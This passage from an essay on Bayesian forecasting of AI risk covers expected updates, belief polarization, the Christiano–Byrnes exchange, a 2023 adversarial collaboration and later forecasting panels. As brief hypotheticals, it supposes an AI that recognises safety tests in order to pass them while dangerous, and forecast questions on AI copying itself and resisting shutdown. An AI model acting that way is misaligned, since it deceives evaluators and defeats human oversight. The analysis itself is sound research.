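Her overall probability of the event is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 9.2%. The threshold view contributes 4.8 points of that, so if the event happens, her belief in that view rises from 30% to 4.8/9.2, or about 52%. Averaging the three risks, weighted by her belief in each view, gives 28% now, 40% if the event happens and 27% if it doesn't. Her estimate has a 9.2% chance of rising by 11.8 points and a 90.8% chance of falling by 1.2, so the expected change is zero.

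A forecaster watching for a rare, worrying event will usually end up slightly less worried, because the event usually won't happen. If one such event were possible every year, her estimate would fall slightly in most years and occasionally jump. Several moves in a row in the same direction therefore don't prove that a forecaster is biased, because the sizes of the moves matter too.

If she had used only the most likely model's estimate, her forecast would have jumped from 20% before the event to 60% after it, because the event made the threshold view more likely than the gradualist one. That is a large change for an event that favors the threshold view by only one bit of evidence.

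The example assumes that the event changes only her belief in the models. It could also change the risk under one of them. If the gradualist model implies that such an event would frighten governments into acting and halve the risk to 10%, her estimate rises to 36% instead of 40%. To stay consistent, she must then set the risk under the gradualist model at nearly 21% if the event doesn't happen.

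### Moving apart on the same evidence

If two people agree on how likely some evidence is if a claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false, they multiply their odds on the claim by the same ratio, so they must move in the same direction. When two people move apart after seeing the same evidence, it is therefore natural to suspect that at least one of them is being unreasonable.

*Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that two people can both follow Bayes' rule on the same evidence and still end up further apart if they disagree about another question that affects what the evidence means.

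Suppose a company announces that its new AI has passed a test for dangerous behaviour. A safe system passes 70% of the time and otherwise makes honest mistakes. A dangerous one passes 30% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 95% if it does. A sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the system can recognise the test, while a worried person thinks there is a 90% chance. (These numbers are invented too.)

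| | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is dangerous, before the test | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that a dangerous system passes | 36.5% | 88.5% |
| Chance that it is dangerous, after a pass | 12% | 65% |
| Chance that it is dangerous, after a fail | 35% | 37% |

The pass widens the gap between them from 40 points to about 54. A fail would nearly have closed it, because the worried person would have concluded that the system was too clumsy to be hiding anything. Neither of them has made a mistake. More results from the same test might not help them, but they could investigate whether the system recognises tests, which is the auxiliary assumption they disagree about.

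The rule on expected updates still distinguishes this from stubbornness. The worried person can reasonably find a pass alarming only if a fail would reassure her. If she would treat both as bad news, either her initial estimate was too low or she isn't updating on the test at all.

### Models without a stated prediction

Many models don't come with probabilities like these. In 2023 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, told Christiano that his belief in a fast takeoff didn't constrain how much money today's AI would make. Byrnes thought that language models lacked something essential and that general AI would work differently. He objected to Christiano's treating the lack of a prediction as a forecast spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. He said we don't think less of the conservation of energy because it doesn't predict the half-life of tritium.

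Christiano answered that a fast takeoff does constrain the money, because it requires that ordinary AI won't transform the world first. Anyone who holds that view must therefore expect growth to stop somewhere between millions and trillions. If they won't say where, an observer has to guess. Christiano admitted that he was in some sense "not allowed" to do this without knowing which update was correct. But he wanted to find out what was true, so he used other people's views as a source of hypotheses whether or not those people had stated forecasts.

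The guess about where revenue will stop growing makes a large difference. There are six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion. Suppose the fast-takeoff view implies that revenue will stop growing somewhere in that range, with an equal chance for each step. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had reached a combined $30 billion a year by the end of 2025, about three and a half steps up. The view implied a 42% probability of revenue getting that far, so it has lost 1.25 bits to a rival view that put the probability at 100%. If the fast-takeoff view instead puts all its probability on the last step, from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, it has lost nothing yet but could still lose everything later. Christiano asked what principle would make $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

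Byrnes replied, with good reason, that nobody sensible would have set the limit very low. Machine translation was already useful in the 1990s, and translation alone is said to be a $60 billion industry. He thought it was common sense to ignore the obvious part of Christiano's forecast and wait to see whether the controversial part came true. That seems right for the first billion dollars but less convincing for the whole increase, since Christiano was also counting abilities that hadn't been obvious in advance, such as writing code well enough to help programmers.

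An observer can reasonably update on her guess at what a model predicts if she remembers that the forecast is hers. If it fails, her version of the model loses probability. She can ask the model's holder to correct that version, and she should try a second guess to see whether her conclusion still holds. She shouldn't report that the holder made a prediction and got it wrong.

In the opposite case, a forecaster makes a precise claim and nobody bets against it. He can still deserve credit, because the second probability in a likelihood ratio doesn't have to come from someone who placed a bet. Suppose he had given a 50% chance to the three companies' revenue landing between $25 billion and $35 billion. The even spread over six steps gives that range 2.4%, so he would have gained 4.4 bits. Had he missed, he would have lost about one. But if everyone following the industry already expected $30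 billion, their forecast is the right comparison, and he gains almost nothing.

The same reasoning helps with a proposal that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed. Christiano would list many specific predictions of smooth progress, and Yudkowsky would bet against the list as a whole without forecasting each item himself. A critic objected that this would measure Christiano against a baseline that existed only in Yudkowsky's head. Yudkowsky could fix that by stating what share of the predictions he expected to come true. Suppose Christiano gave each of ten independent predictions an 80% chance, and Yudkowsky expected about 60% of them to come true. Eight successes would then favour Christiano by 1.3 bits, and six would favour Yudkowsky by 1.5.

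### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one about AI that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025.

The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven were researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

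The two groups argued for eight weeks on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. In the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view and help look for cruxes. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small convergence came from the arguments. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said their reason was the political response to AI in the months after GPT-4 came out.

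Moving someone from 0.12% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of 208, or 7.7 bits. None of the questions the groups found was likely to provide nearly that much evidence. The groups and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then used the rule on expected updates to work out how likely each person should think catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

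| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes, if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25%, 22.8% | 1% | 1%, 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6%, 32.4% | 3% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28%, 16.7% | 5% | 1%, 0.02% |
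| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40%, 18.9% | 2% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| Weapons able to cause extinction come closer | 40% | 25%, 25% | 20% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20%, 23.8% | 20% | 0.12%, 0.10% |

Each figure is the median of its group, so the rows needn't balance as one person's beliefs must.

The METR question would do the most to narrow the gap between the two sides. For a typical pair, one from each group, it should shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments about AI but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned would relax a little if years passed without one. Ten questions this good, each removing 5% of the remaining gap, would still leave about 60% of the disagreement.

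The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group cared about whether researchers were learning to control AI, while the sceptics cared about lethal technology and real cases of AI seeking power. Several popular topics mattered to hardly anyone. For example, the median person in each group would not change their estimate at all if the American economy grew by more than 4% a year on average until 2030.

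The most informative question for the concerned was about Christiano's kind of growth. It asked whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, which the concerned thought 43% likely and the sceptics 2%. But participants interpreted such growth differently. One of the concerned would have lowered their estimate of the risk to perhaps 25%, because humanity would have survived a year alongside AI far more capable than humans. One sceptic thought it might mean that AI had spread before anyone developed adequate controls.

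The mathematics question shows how little a surprise can matter. The AI proofs of 2026 would presumably count as a yes, which would give the sceptics a one-bit advantage over the concerned, even though the proofs alarmed Yudkowsky. By the participants' figures, the concerned should become slightly less worried and the sceptics should barely change their views.

### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. One was that the two sides hadn't listened to each other. The researchers thought this unlikely, because participants had worked for 25 to 100 hours and could summarise the opposing arguments well.

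That evidence is only moderate, as they acknowledge. A person can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views left out the first point that group had listed, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics also spent more time on the project, a median of 80 hours compared with 31 for the concerned, and had assigned reading and sessions with experts on AI risk. They had already kept their low estimates through a tournament built around persuasion, so the organisers had selected people who were hard to persuade.

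Another possibility was that the groups expected different things by 2030. The cruxes explain little of the gap, but the researchers never asked how people would react to several surprises together, and better questions may exist. The rule that a forecast must equal the average of the forecasts you expect to hold later also keeps the numbers small. A sceptic at 0.1% can't put the chance of later reaching 1% above 10%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

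The answer to a single question can bring people who disagree a lot much closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests this is unlikely, because otherwise they would already disagree less, but that doesn't follow. In an example from the institute's own full report, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and under 1% if not, but Alice thinks such a transformation is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 44% likely. Learning whether it happens would remove nearly all of their disagreement. The 2023 groups lacked a question like that because they disagreed about what events would mean as well as which would happen.

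Rosenberg and colleagues give one reason why people disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down. When told to imagine that the answer is yes, someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless incident that technically meets the definition. Both answer honestly, but they have different events in mind. A stricter definition would help, though it would also make a yes less likely.

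Long-term expectations explained the disagreement better. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the concerned group putting the chance at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The concerned group put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

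The apparent near-agreement comes from a last question that allowed far more time and added outcomes such as half the population dying or human well-being falling very low. The extra outcomes explain only part of the gap before 2100, since the groups still gave probabilities of 32% and 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity by then. Nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years, and most research on forecasting skill covers questions checkable within two years.

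The remaining explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to arguments with several steps. This explanation is rather thin, because the study didn't check whether the concerned reason this way about other subjects. A reader of the summary suggested that the concerned may have no choice but to argue this way. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to supply an argument for it, while a sceptic can point to the past.

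Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. For the sceptics, whether this happened was the most informative question. Watching peers makes sense if they would change their minds only in response to surprising news. But it doesn't tell an outsider what that news would be, and no one would update if everyone waited for their peers to do so first.

Small changes of mind are normal in such projects. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

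### The tournament's first results

The sceptics came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. The median superforecaster put these chances at 0.38% and 2.13%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

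By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
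| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse in all four cases. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by 65 to 1, or six bits. But they all reflect language models improving faster than people expected, so the real ratio is much lower.

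Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the experts did worse on it. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median expert had expected 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assume nothing will change, or assume the current trend will continue. This was partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends. The result also suggests a tougher standard for precise forecasts about AI, which should get credit only for improving on an extension of the current trend.

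The Forecasting Research Institute also compared forecasters' accuracy with their beliefs about the long term. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about 2100 as the less accurate ones. The overall scores are therefore almost no help in choosing between the two camps.

The AI results are still somewhat relevant, because the 38 questions mix AI with other topics, and a forecaster's skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have nothing to do with her judgement about AI. The superforecasters' errors are decent evidence that they underestimated the speed of AI. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, since a person could be badly wrong about the Olympiad and right that humans are hard to wipe out.

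The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If he does, that will be 3.2 bits of evidence for the experts' forecast over the superforecasters', and if he doesn't, it will be about an eighth of a bit in the other direction.

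### What newer panels show

Since 2025 the institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the first results, including a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the proof came 14 years before the deadline. If the panel had spread its 60% evenly over the period, it would have given only about a 5% chance of this happening before the end of November 2026.

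The panel had begun to change its forecasts before that proof. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's importance by 2040 for a second time, nine months after the first. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The public's forecasts barely changed, but the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups.

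These changes are modest. About three-quarters of the 264 stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point. An average rise after nine surprising months doesn't break the rule on expected updates, because the rule applies to what people expect before the news. If they could already foresee that the next nine months would raise their answers again, they should have raised them further already.

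The experts may still have been updating too slowly. The same survey, in April and May 2026, asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours, so AI had made most of the year's expected progress in under three weeks.

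Superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than experts do. They predicted that AI would complete 8-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts predicted 2030. They expected most of the panel to agree that AGI exists in 2047, and the experts expected this in 2050, both assuming it happens before 2100. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts, predicting that AI would win Olympiad gold in 2035 when the experts said 2030. The group that had made the larger errors about AI seems to have corrected more, as one would hope, though the tournament and the panel didn't have the same participants.

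It is harder to say whether forecasters have become more worried. The panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the death of a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. An expert with those estimates who thought slow progress 75% likely and rapid progress 25% likely should put the overall risk at 4%.

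A critic of the panel's earlier surveys objected that even its slow scenario described something close to AGI by 2030. If so, the scenarios left out the outcomes that people who hold the slow-change view consider most likely, and the 2% may not reflect what they believe about the world they expect.

The experts in the 2022 tournament had given the same kind of catastrophe a 12% chance, higher than either of the panel's figures. The difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel draws on a different group. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Researchers would have to ask the tournament's original participants again to find out whether the experts have changed their minds.
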